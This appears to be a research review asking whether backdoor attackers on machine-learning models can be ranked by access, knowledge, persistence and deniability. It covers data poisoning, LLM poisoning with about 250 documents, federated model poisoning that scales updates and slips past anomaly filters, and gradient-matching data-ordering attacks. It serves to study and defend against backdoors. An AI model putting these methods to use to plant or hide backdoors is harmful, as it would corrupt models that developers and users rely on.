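# Do backdoor attackers form a strict hierarchy? Access, knowledge, persistence and deniability

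## Backdoors and the usual ranking of attackers

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from many examples. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and they are hard to read off the weights. A backdoor is a hidden rule of this kind that makes the model behave as an attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. It leaves the model's behaviour nearly unchanged otherwise. Ordinary tests contain no triggers, so a backdoored model passes them.

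Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system. In their scenario, a company had replaced its badge readers with cameras, and an attacker wanted to be recognised as an employee with access to most rooms. They added about 50 doctored samples to a training set of about 600,000. Each showed a face overlaid with a pattern, such as black-framed glasses, and was labelled with the employee's name. The trained system identified faces with the pattern as that employee more than 90% of the time. The attacker knew neither the model's design nor the rest of the training data.

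In language models the trigger is usually a string of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that models use to build text). The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish after it. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

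### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute it on inputs from every class except the target class, since an image already in the target class would count as a success even without a backdoor. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep close to a clean model's. In an early experiment on handwritten digits in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the trigger worked more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.17%. In a second experiment, on text, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switches a model from English to German. The success rate there is the share of triggered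 outputs that switch, and the clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that do not.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as a function π that turns an input x into a nearby input π(x), such that the model gives the target label on π(x) with probability at least 1 − ε for some small ε. A trigger therefore need not be a fixed sticker or phrase. In the paper's experiments, after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other patterns found by searching the model still worked more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the backdoor is the rule in the model, and the attacker's trigger is one of several ways to activate it.

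The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered. Gu and colleagues' digit attack used a rate of one in ten, and Chen and colleagues' glasses attack used less than one in ten thousand. The language-model results are evidence against researchers' long-held view that the rate measures how much effort a poisoning attack takes. At least up to 13 billion weights, the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than the rate. The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

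Attackers also differ in whether they control the training labels. In the simplest attack, called dirty-label or corrupted-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger on a picture of a stop sign and labels it "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that really show speed-limit signs, so every label is right. But the model can classify such pictures from their ordinary features, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training error. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore perturbs the pictures slightly first, so that they become hard to classify and the trigger becomes the easier cue, while a human still agrees with the label. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often than attacks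 that may change the labels.

### Who can tamper, step by step

Training data comes first, and more people can reach it than any later step. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive manipulation, in which an outsider leaves corrupted material on the web for a scraper to collect, from active manipulation, in which the outsider sends samples straight to whoever compiles the data, for example through a chatbot or a spam filter that learns from its users. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker publishes a benchmark, or a training set for one, whose poisoned examples raise a developer's score, which gives the developer a motive to train on them. One of the attackers in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), on language-model agents, plants the trigger in the environment where a teacher model works. The records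 of the teacher's work then carry the trigger into the next model's training data, without the attacker touching the dataset. In what follows, a *data contributor* is an attacker who can add or alter some training examples and do nothing else.

Attackers who supply training data don't always control its labels. *3S-Attack* (2025) covers both a person who posts poisoned samples online and a firm hired to collect or label data, and the firm has more control over the victim's dataset. If the victim scrapes a person's pictures and labels them in-house, that person can't control the labels and is limited to clean-label poisoning.

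Next the training code groups the examples into batches and updates the weights after each batch. Whoever runs the training, or writes the code that feeds it, decides which examples go in each batch and in what order the batches come. The grouping has some effect even when the data stay the same. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it depends on the number of successive updates on poisoned data.

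Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are. Developers often take the code that computes the loss from public libraries with tens of thousands of lines. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that hides in this code. The altered code creates inputs containing the trigger from whatever data pass through it and adds the backdoor as a second training goal. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model.

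The people who build or train a model can change its architecture (the layout of the network), and so can anyone who repackages it later. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack by Tang and colleagues that adds a small module to a finished model without changing its existing weights. Because the attack changes the architecture, Goldblum and colleagues place it outside the standard threat model (the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do).

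The main attacker with access to the weights is the *trainer*, who runs the training process and can change the data, its order, the loss and the weights. An intruder can also change the weights after deployment. Rakin and colleagues worked out that flipping just 84 bits, out of the 88 million that store an image classifier's weights in a server's memory, would backdoor it. Gao and colleagues point out that they did not carry out the memory attack.

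A *model publisher* is an attacker who releases a finished model that the victim downloads and may train further. This model need not be the victim's main one. In *BadSkill* (2026), the attacker ships a small backdoored classifier inside a skill, an add-on package for an AI agent, and has no control over the agent's central language model or software.

Finally, somebody has to present the trigger when the model is used. Goldblum and colleagues build their taxonomy of dataset threats on this point. Training-only attacks, such as swapping labels to make a spam filter worse, need no access to the system once it is running. Backdoor attacks need both tampering at training time and a trigger at use, but they let the attacker redirect a much broader range of inputs. The taxonomy divides backdoor attacks into those that work on any model trained on the poisoned data and those tailored to one model,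 which tend to be stronger but require more knowledge.

### How surveys rank the attackers

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, condense all this into three scenarios. In the first, the victim trains on a dataset from a third party. In the second, the victim hands a clean dataset, a model structure and a training schedule to a third-party platform, such as a cloud service, which does the training. In the third, the victim adopts a finished model from a third party. The survey's authors then mark what each side controls:

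| Scenario | Attacker: training set | Attacker: training schedule | Attacker: model | Attacker: inference pipeline | Defender: training set | Defender: training schedule | Defender: model | Defender: inference pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party dataset | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Third-party platform | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Third-party model | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | partly | yes |

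The inference pipeline is everything done to an input around the model during use, such as cleaning up an image before the model classifies it. "Partly" means that a victim can modify the pipeline if they have the model's files, but not if they only send queries to the model over the internet.

On the attacker's side, each row keeps every "yes" from the row above and adds one. Li and colleagues conclude that attackers' capacities increase from the first scenario to the third while defenders' capacities decrease. They also say that an attack designed for an earlier scenario can occur in the later ones, and that a defender in an earlier scenario can use defences designed for a later one. Inferring what attackers can achieve from what they control, as this rule does, requires additional conditions.

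The platform in the table's second row is marked "no" for replacing the network, although it runs the training and could swap in a different one. Li and colleagues rule this out because the user specified the structure and would notice. Unlike the other "no" entries, which reflect a lack of access, this one reflects a risk of discovery.

The rule also holds in only one direction, because an attack first shown with a high-ranked attacker may need much less than that attacker has. Gu and colleagues had in mind an attacker who trained the model, a cloud service to which the victim had outsourced the work. As Goldblum and colleagues note, Chen and colleagues showed in the same year that the method works without any access to the training, and with far fewer poisoned examples.

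Guo and colleagues, from Barni's group, use two levels in their overview. Under full control, the attacker trains the model, knows every detail of the training, and can poison the data, mislabel it and design a special loss that helps embed the backdoor. Under partial control, somebody else trains the model, and the attacker interferes with data collection and sometimes with labelling. Li's platform and model scenarios both fall under full control, and attackers who edit weights directly after training fall outside the scheme. A partial-control attacker has to make the poisoned samples look like the rest, because the trainer may inspect the dataset. A full-control attacker has to hide the backdoor from a user who sees only the finished model, and sometimes only its outputs.

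Gao and colleagues list six attack surfaces: code poisoning, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning (in which many participants train a shared model and a central server sees only the updates they send) and post-deployment tampering. They give no single ranking of the six, but they say outsourced training gives the attacker the most control and the highest success rate, close to 100%. They also say code poisoning rests on the weakest assumptions, since the attacker has no access to the data or the model, yet could reach the most victims. Which attacker ranks first therefore depends on whether the ranking is by control or by reach.

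Researchers still grade attackers by access. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes threat models ranging from full to severely limited access, with a wide range of mixed cases in between. According to Abad and colleagues, the standard attacker controls the training data, the training process or both. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still uses the attacker from Li's first row, who can change the dataset but has no access to anything else.

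### Ladders and partial orders

A ladder, which mathematicians call a total order, is a ranking where one of any two members ranks at least as high as the other. People ranked by height are an example. A partial order must also be consistent (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C), but it can include incomparable pairs, which cannot be ranked against each other.

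Suppose a school caretaker has a key to the front gate, Ana has keys to the gate and the library, and Ben has keys to the gate and the laboratory. Under the rule that one person ranks at least as high as another if they can open every door the other can, Ana and Ben both rank above the caretaker. The rule doesn't rank Ana and Ben against each other, because each can enter a room the other can't. Counting doors would put everyone in a single order, but if Ana's keys also opened the gym, she would rank above Ben, three doors to two, and still be unable to enter the laboratory.

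The same rule, applied to the columns of the table, ranks Li's three attackers in a single order. Other attackers are harder to rank. Someone who writes poisoned loss code controls the loss but no data, while a data contributor controls some data but no code. Goldblum and colleagues note that a participant in federated learning, the most common form of collaborative learning, may have complete control over their own data, labels and updates but has access to only a small part of the whole training set. The publisher of a large dataset has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Even when neither of two attackers has all the other's access, one might still do better at everything an attacker cares about. The remaining question is whether the people who could plant a backdoor can be ranked in a single order once we count what they can change, what they know, how long their backdoors last and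 how easily they can deny having planted them.

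## When more access must mean more capability

The rule that an attack designed for one scenario can also occur in the later ones is plausible, because people with more access can leave the extra access unused and do what people with less access would have done. Li and colleagues apply the rule to Gu and colleagues' BadNets attack, which they consider a threat in all three of their scenarios. The attack consists of poisoning some training data, which a dataset supplier, a training platform and a model publisher can all do. The reasoning behind the rule can be turned into a proof, but only under conditions that people who rank attackers usually don't state.

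### The containment argument

Suppose an attacker with knowledge K can choose from a set of actions, A. Each action is a complete plan of interference, such as "add these 250 documents to the training data", "train on these data with this altered loss" or "do nothing". The payoff is a number for how well an outcome suits the attacker. It might rise with the attack success rate and fall if the victim discovers the backdoor. Because training is partly random, the attacker compares actions by their expected payoff, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let V(A, K) be the highest expected payoff the attacker can get.

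The containment argument is that if A′ includes every action in A, then V(A′, K) ≥ V(A, K). The proof takes two lines:

Let a be the best plan in A for an attacker who knows K, with expected payoff V(A, K). Since A′ also contains a, an attacker with A′ can carry it out for the same expected payoff, so the best plan in A′ has an expected payoff of at least V(A, K).

Suppose a data contributor can either poison some data, which is worth 6, or do nothing, which is worth 0. A trainer has the same options and can also alter the loss. If altering the loss is worth 9, the trainer does that and gets 9. If it is worth only 4, the trainer poisons the data and gets 6. The trainer gets at least 6, whatever altering the loss is worth.

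The same reasoning applies to knowledge, since an attacker can ignore a fact just as it can choose not to use a power. An attacker with more actions and more knowledge does at least as well as one with less of both. If one attacker has more actions and the other knows more, we can't use this argument to rank them.

The proof depends on four conditions:

1. The larger set of actions really contains the smaller one. Both attackers must be able to interfere with the same victim's pipeline, and for equally long. A cloud platform hired for one training run can alter the data for that run, but a poisoned web page might also end up in the data for the victim's next model.
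2. Both attackers know the same things, or the one with more access knows at least as much. If the best plan depends on which defence the victim uses, an attacker who doesn't know the defence may be able to carry out the plan but has no way to pick it.
3. The same outcome is worth the same to both attackers. Copying a plan copies its effects on the model, but a discovered backdoor might ruin a company that sells models and cost an anonymous contributor nothing.
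4. The victim responds in the same way to both. If a firm tests downloaded models more thoroughly than models it trained itself, a publisher who copies a data contributor's plan faces harder tests than the contributor did.

The condition about the victim's response can be loosened a little. Suppose the victim has a set of possible defences and always uses the one that hurts the attacker most. If the attacker's options grow while the victim's shrink, the attacker does at least as well as before, because the old plan is still available and the victim can't find a more damaging reply in a smaller set. The table by Li and colleagues has this structure. A victim who uses a third-party dataset can clean it, while a victim who hands the training to a platform can't, though both can fine-tune the finished model on a small clean dataset. This is why Li and colleagues can say that defences designed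 for the later scenarios also work in the earlier ones.

However, the table lists what victims can do, and real victims use only some of the available defences. Their choice probably depends on how much they trust the source of the data or model.

### Why a benchmark can't refute the argument

The conclusion is only that the attacker with more access does *at least as well*. The extra access helps only if one of the added actions beats every action in the smaller set. Otherwise, the two attackers tie. Cryptographically undetectable backdoors, which a malicious trainer can plant and a data contributor can't, are one example of an added action with a clear use. Without such examples, the argument is compatible with a ranking in which most attackers tie.

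The conclusion is also about the best possible plan, including plans nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment measures one plan. Suppose a benchmark includes a poison-only attack that succeeds 90% of the time and an attack with control over training that succeeds 70% of the time. The trainer could have poisoned the data instead, so the result doesn't show that data contributors are more capable than trainers. The 90% is a lower bound on what a data contributor can achieve in that setting and, by containment, on what a trainer can achieve. If someone with more access really couldn't match someone with less, at least one of the four conditions must have failed.

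Experiments can still give some idea of how much the extra access is worth, but only if little else differs between the attackers. Published results often don't meet this condition. *SoK* reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and finds inconsistent setups, metrics and threat models. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, and only about 20% on the harder ImageNet-1K. *SoK* also reports more than 3,000 new experiments, in which the effectiveness of defences varied a lot with the setup. If an attack with more access scores higher in one paper than a poison-only attack scores in another, the reason may be the dataset or the tuning. The more useful experiments keep the victim and the task the same and change only what the attacker controls.

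### Federated learning: the same participants with more control

Federated learning allows such a comparison. In each round, the central server sends the current shared model to a random group of participants, such as phones, and averages the updates they send back.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023) distinguishes two ways to attack through compromised participants. In data poisoning, the attacker can change the participants' data but can't control their training or what they upload. In model poisoning, the attacker can do all three. According to *FLAME* (2021), model poisoning requires full control of some of the participants. If both attackers have compromised the same participants for the same period, the model poisoner can do everything the data poisoner can.

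Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced model poisoning and measured its advantage. The data poisoner's main problem is the averaging. If G is the shared model and Lᵢ is the model that participant i has after local training, the server computes:

new G = G + (η/n) × the sum of (Lᵢ − G) over the selected participants

Here n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate that the server sets. In the paper's image experiment, n was 100 and η was 1, so each participant moved the shared model only a hundredth of the way towards their own model. Averaging cancels most of a backdoored update, and the rest soon fades from the shared model.

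A model poisoner can get around this by scaling up the update. If X is the backdoored model the attacker wants everyone to have, the attacker uploads G + γ(X − G), with γ = n/η, which was 100 in this experiment. The server's division by 100 cancels the scaling. Once the shared model has nearly finished learning, the honest updates roughly cancel each other, so the new shared model is close to X. An attacker who can only change data can't do this, because the ordinary software computes the update.

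In the image experiment, the server selected ten of the 100 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. In a second experiment, 83,293 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, with 100 users per round, and the attacker wanted it to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. As a baseline, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used an attacker who only added backdoor examples to the compromised participants' training data.

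When the server picked one compromised participant in a single round, model poisoning immediately raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Data poisoning failed completely. Other tests gave attackers more participants and repeated attempts over 100 rounds. On images, a model poisoner with 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. In word prediction, a model poisoner needed 0.01% of the participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, and a data poisoner needed 2.5% for a similar effect. The paper's introduction gives 8 participants against 400 for this experiment, a ratio of 50 rather than 250, but model poisoning has a large advantage either way.

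The paper also tested a trigger like the one in BadNets, a fixed pattern of pixels that makes the model classify any image as a bird. Model poisoning worked, but data poisoning left the success rate at 10%, which is chance level because a tenth of the images were birds.

These numbers probably overstate what control over training and uploads is worth in general. The baseline was a simple recipe, and a data poisoner who designed the examples carefully might have done better. The models were also small, with 2.7 million and 10 million weights. But the gap arises because the system averages many contributions, and in any such system an attacker gains by controlling the size of their own.

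The obvious defence is for the server to reject updates that look unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected this and designed two ways around it. In the first, the attacker adds a term to the loss that penalises whatever the server's detector would notice, so that training favours a backdoored model that seems normal. The second is simpler and works against detectors that check only the size of an update. The attacker trains the backdoored model as usual, then scales the update up only as far as the detector allows. Goldblum and colleagues describe later attacks that get past defences based on the size and variance of updates by keeping both within limits. The attack variants in *FLAME* include scaling updates down to make them harder to spot.

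By the containment argument, even a perfect filter for manipulated updates could only reduce the model poisoner to the data poisoner's capability, since the model poisoner can always run the ordinary software on poisoned data. This assumes that the server applies the same filter to everyone. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects participants' privacy by showing the server only the combined update, so the server can't filter individual updates at all.

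More control doesn't guarantee a good attack, though. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a version of model poisoning that trains on the backdoor examples with a higher learning rate. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the shared model forgets such a backdoor so quickly that the attacker has to take part in every round. They recommend a lower learning rate, which requires no additional access.

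### The same trigger with and without control of training

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, made a similar comparison outside federated learning, attacking models that classify time series such as heart recordings and network traffic. Their attack uses a generator, a second neural network that produces a slightly different trigger for each input. They tested it with one attacker who trains and publishes the classifier, and another who poisons 10% of the data that the victim uses to train the classifier.

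The experiments covered 13 datasets and three types of classifier, giving 39 pairs of results. The attacker who controlled training reached a 100% success rate in 19 of the 39 and averaged 98.2% in the rest. The attacker who only poisoned data averaged 81.6%. Control of training gave the higher success rate in every pair, by 6 to 27 percentage points. It also reduced accuracy on clean inputs by less, about 2 percentage points rather than about 5.

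The likely reason is that the attacker trains the generator and a classifier in turns, so the triggers get better at fooling the classifier while the classifier learns to recognise them. A trainer can publish that classifier, whereas a data contributor has to hope that a new one, trained by someone else on a fixed set of poisoned examples, also learns to recognise the triggers. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the poison-only version is also weaker because the training set lacks the clean originals of the poisoned examples.

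This comparison is better matched than most because both attackers used the same kind of trigger. But the method suits the trainer, since it was built around training the two networks together. A method designed for data contributors might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, 10% of the data is a lot for an outsider to supply, and a contributor with less would presumably have done worse.

### What each kind of access leaves behind

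Attackers also want their backdoors to go unnoticed, and extra access might help with that too. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten published attacks on image classifiers leave in three places:

- In the input, they measured how much the trigger changes the image.
- In the model's features (its internal representation of an image), they measured how far images with the trigger stand apart from ordinary ones.
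- In the weights, they measured whether the backdoor sits in a few unusually sensitive channels, which are groups of units in the network.

They ran the attacks on four image datasets, mostly at two poisoning rates each, which gave 76 backdoored models of the main architecture. Within each dataset, they scored the attacks by the rank of their traces, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest.

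Five of the attacks only poison data. Four also control the training. One, DFBA, edits a finished model without using any training data.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker controls | Input trace | Feature trace | Weight trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | one small patch | data only | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | data only | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | second image mixed in | data only | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
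| Adap-Blend | second image mixed in | data only | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern | data only | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| BppAttack | coarser colours | data and training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet | slight warping | data and training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Grond | optimised pattern | data and training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | style filter | data and training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
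| DFBA | one small patch | finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

On a simple average of these scores, the attacks that control training change the input less than the poison-only attacks (0.44 against 0.63). They leave larger traces in the features (0.61 against 0.45) and similar ones in the weights (0.53 against 0.49). But the attacks within each group differ so much that these averages are weak evidence about the effect of access. Among the four that control training, the input trace ranges from 0.15 to 0.86. The kind of trace an attack is designed to hide seems to matter more. WaNet and BppAttack use triggers designed to be invisible to people, and their input traces are small. Grond spreads the backdoor over many channels during training, and it has the smallest weight trace.

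Adap-Patch, which only poisons data, left the smallest feature trace, even compared with attacks that have more access. It weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, so the model represents images with the trigger much like ordinary ones. This is consistent with the containment argument, because a trainer can use Adap-Patch too. None of the ten attacks had the smallest trace in all three places, so an attacker who cares about all three has to compromise. Whatever the attacker's priorities, a trainer who shares them has more attacks to choose from than a poison-only attacker does.

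Some attacks leave a small trace only because they failed. Adap-Patch reached a 60% success rate in only two of eight configurations. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 30.1% of the time. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated a configuration in which it had worked 14 more times, and 13 of the 15 runs had success rates of at least 80%. On two of the three feature measures, every run left a smaller trace than any of 28 models backdoored with four other attacks. On the third measure, the results overlapped. So failure probably doesn't explain the small trace, at least in that setting.

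DFBA succeeded about 100% of the time on all four datasets and needed no data. It puts the backdoor into a single channel per layer, which makes it very easy to spot for anyone who examines the weights in the right way. On CIFAR-10, one measure of how strongly the trigger activates a channel was 413 for DFBA and at most 14.3 for any other attack. These results cover only one way of editing a model, and a publisher who can also train the model could choose another.

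There was almost no trade-off between a small trace in the input and a high success rate, and BppAttack and DFBA had both, but the smallest traces in the features and weights came with lower success rates. There's weaker evidence that shrinking one trace enlarges another. The correlation between input and weight traces was −0.24, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07, so it may be zero.

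Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of attacks, since the attacks differ in their threat models. A victim also wouldn't necessarily find a large trace. Only one of the measures can be computed from the weights alone, and the others need clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned examples, which a real victim may not have. The study shows that control over training gives attackers more ways to hide a backdoor, but not that they can hide it everywhere at once.

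### How much more data access adds

The containment argument also applies to attackers who differ only in how much data they can supply. Anyone who can place 500 poisoned documents in a training set can also place only 250, so an attacker's capability can't fall as their share of the data grows. How fast it rises has to be measured, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that it levels off early for simple backdoors.

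In their main experiment, with the backdoor that produces gibberish, they trained each of four model sizes on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, to test whether clean data dilutes the poison at a fixed model size. They ran each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, which made 72 models in total.

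To test for the backdoor, they let each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was over 200 at the end of training for every model size.

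An attacker who wanted a model to produce gibberish on command achieved little with 100 poisoned documents, succeeded with 250, and gained little from adding more. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, while the largest model trained on 260 billion. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an outsider could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That is roughly 1,700 times the share needed for the largest model. For this goal, someone who controls the whole dataset may be hardly better off than someone who can edit a small part of it.

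Two more sets of experiments support the same conclusion. In one, which tested the switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues continued training a public model with 6.9 billion weights from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests when there was no trigger. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights.

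Control over the order of the data might make an attack more effective. Poisoned examples worked less well when they were packed into the same batches, so a trainer could strengthen the attack by spreading them out. But this effect appeared only at high concentrations. A few hundred documents scattered among billions are already spread out, so a trainer would gain little from rearranging them.

The levelling-off might not hold for harder goals. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones, such as making an agent take harmful actions in certain situations, would need more data. They also don't know whether the pattern continues beyond 13 billion weights, which is small for a current model. The failed attack with 100 documents used only one recipe, and better-designed documents might have succeeded.

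The biggest gap is what happens after the poisoning. The pretrained models didn't go through the safety training that normally precedes release. When the German-switching models were trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. In one case the success rate dropped faster than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the paper draws no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. But if the mixture matters, someone who controls how the data are mixed could have an advantage over someone who only contributes data, and that advantage would show up only after further training.

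## Attackers who control different parts of the training pipeline

The three attackers in Li and colleagues' table meet the first condition of the containment argument, that the larger set of actions contains the smaller one. Real attackers often have narrower access. Training a large model uses storage systems, sampling software, loss code and compilers from many suppliers, and an intruder may get into only one of them.

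One attacker *contains* another if the first can carry out every plan that the second can against the same victim. Two attackers are *incomparable* if each can successfully attack some victim that the other can't. Attackers with different access aren't necessarily incomparable, because different actions can have the same effect on the model. Better evidence that attackers A and B are incomparable is one defence that stops A but not B, together with another that stops B but not A.

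### Choosing which genuine examples come next

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who, unlike a data contributor, can't add or alter any example or label but decides which examples the model sees next. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way of training on small random batches. The attacker's code might sit in the operating system that handles file requests, in the disk, or in the software that does the random sampling. For a large model, different organisations may control these components.

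Let θₖ be the model's weights before update k, and let Xₖ be the next batch. The gradient ∇L(Xₖ, θₖ) is a list of numbers showing how the loss on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly. An ordinary update moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces the loss:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(Xₖ, θₖ)

Someone who can poison the data adds a set of poisoned examples Pₖ, which contributes a gradient of its own:

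θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η [∇L(Xₖ, θₖ) + ∇L(Pₖ, θₖ)]

The examples affect the weights only through the gradient, which combines the contributions of all the examples in the batch. Very different batches can therefore produce nearly the same update. The attacker looks for a batch Cₖ of genuine, correctly labelled examples that moves the weights as the poisoned ones would:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(Cₖ, θₖ), where ∇L(Cₖ, θₖ) ≈ ∇L(Pₖ, θₖ)

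To find it, the attacker searches the genuine training set X for the batch that solves

minimise ‖∇L(Pₖ, θₖ) − ∇L(Cₖ, θₖ)‖ᵖ over batches Cₖ from X

The double bars measure the distance between the two gradients, and Shumailov and colleagues used p = 2. The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker privately puts the trigger on some training images and gives them the target label.
2. They compute the gradient that these images would produce if the model trained on them.
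3. They draw 300 random batches of genuine examples and keep the one with the closest gradient.
4. They pass that batch to the victim's training software, which updates the model as usual.

The victim's model never trains on an image with the trigger. Finding the best possible batch is computationally intractable, but the attacker doesn't need it. With 300 random draws, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is among the closest 1% of all batches. A poor match does little harm because the model can still learn the backdoor over the next few batches. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack worked best when they filled up to 30% of each batch with ordinary examples and chose only the rest to match.

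The method can fail if the genuine gradients don't vary in enough directions. For example, if a model had two weights and every genuine gradient were a multiple of (1, 2), no choice of genuine examples could imitate a poisoned gradient of (1, 1). According to Shumailov and colleagues, larger datasets help the attacker because they offer more batches to choose from.

An attacker who can't see the victim's model can't compute its gradients, so they train a surrogate model on the same batches and use its gradients instead. They don't know the data in advance but see each batch on its way to the victim's model. Training the surrogate takes computing power, which might be hard to hide in a disk or an operating system.

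### How well the ordering attack works

Shumailov and colleagues tested the ordering attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes. They trained a classifier normally for ten passes through the data, then fed it chosen batches. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five of these batches. Training on poisoned data gave a trigger accuracy (the attack success rate) of 99%. The ordering attack reached 91% (± 13) when the attacker could see the model and 68% (± 19) when the attacker had only a surrogate model.

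These two figures come from different batch sizes, so the difference between them doesn't isolate how much seeing the model helps the attacker. The full results are below, as percentages, with the standard deviation across target classes. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image, and the other was nine white lines at the top. A model without a backdoor scores about 10%.

| Batch size | Poisoned data | Flag, model visible | Flag, surrogate only | Lines, model visible | Lines, surrogate only |
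|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.7 | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 17.6 ± 3.7 |
| 64 | 99.6 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 16.6 ± 4.8 |
| 128 | 99.7 | 69.5 ± 20.7 | 68.1 ± 18.6 | 21.8 ± 4.5 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

With the flag trigger, seeing the model raised the ordering attack's success rate by about 35 percentage points at a batch size of 32 and by almost nothing at 128. The white lines trigger barely worked. So the ordering attack depends heavily on the trigger, and adding poisoned images is much more reliable. The ordering attack did less damage to accuracy on ordinary images, though. At a batch size of 32, accuracy was 79.6% for a normally trained model, 78.5% after the ordering attack with the model visible, and 73.3% after training on poisoned data. The differences were smaller at the other batch sizes.

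The backdoor also requires repeating some training examples and omitting others, which Shumailov and colleagues call replacement. They sabotaged training without it, using reordering (changing the order of whole batches) and reshuffling (moving examples between batches). Reordering cut test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 to 15 points, and reshuffling left the model close to random guessing. A victim who checked that every example appeared exactly once in each pass would presumably notice replacement, but the same check wouldn't reveal reordering or reshuffling.

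### What a table of requirements leaves out

Shumailov and colleagues compare their attacks with others that interfere with training. Grosse and colleagues tamper with the initial weights (adversarial initialisation), and Salem and colleagues vary the trigger (dynamic triggers). Poisoned Frogs, by Shafahi and colleagues, is a clean-label attack.

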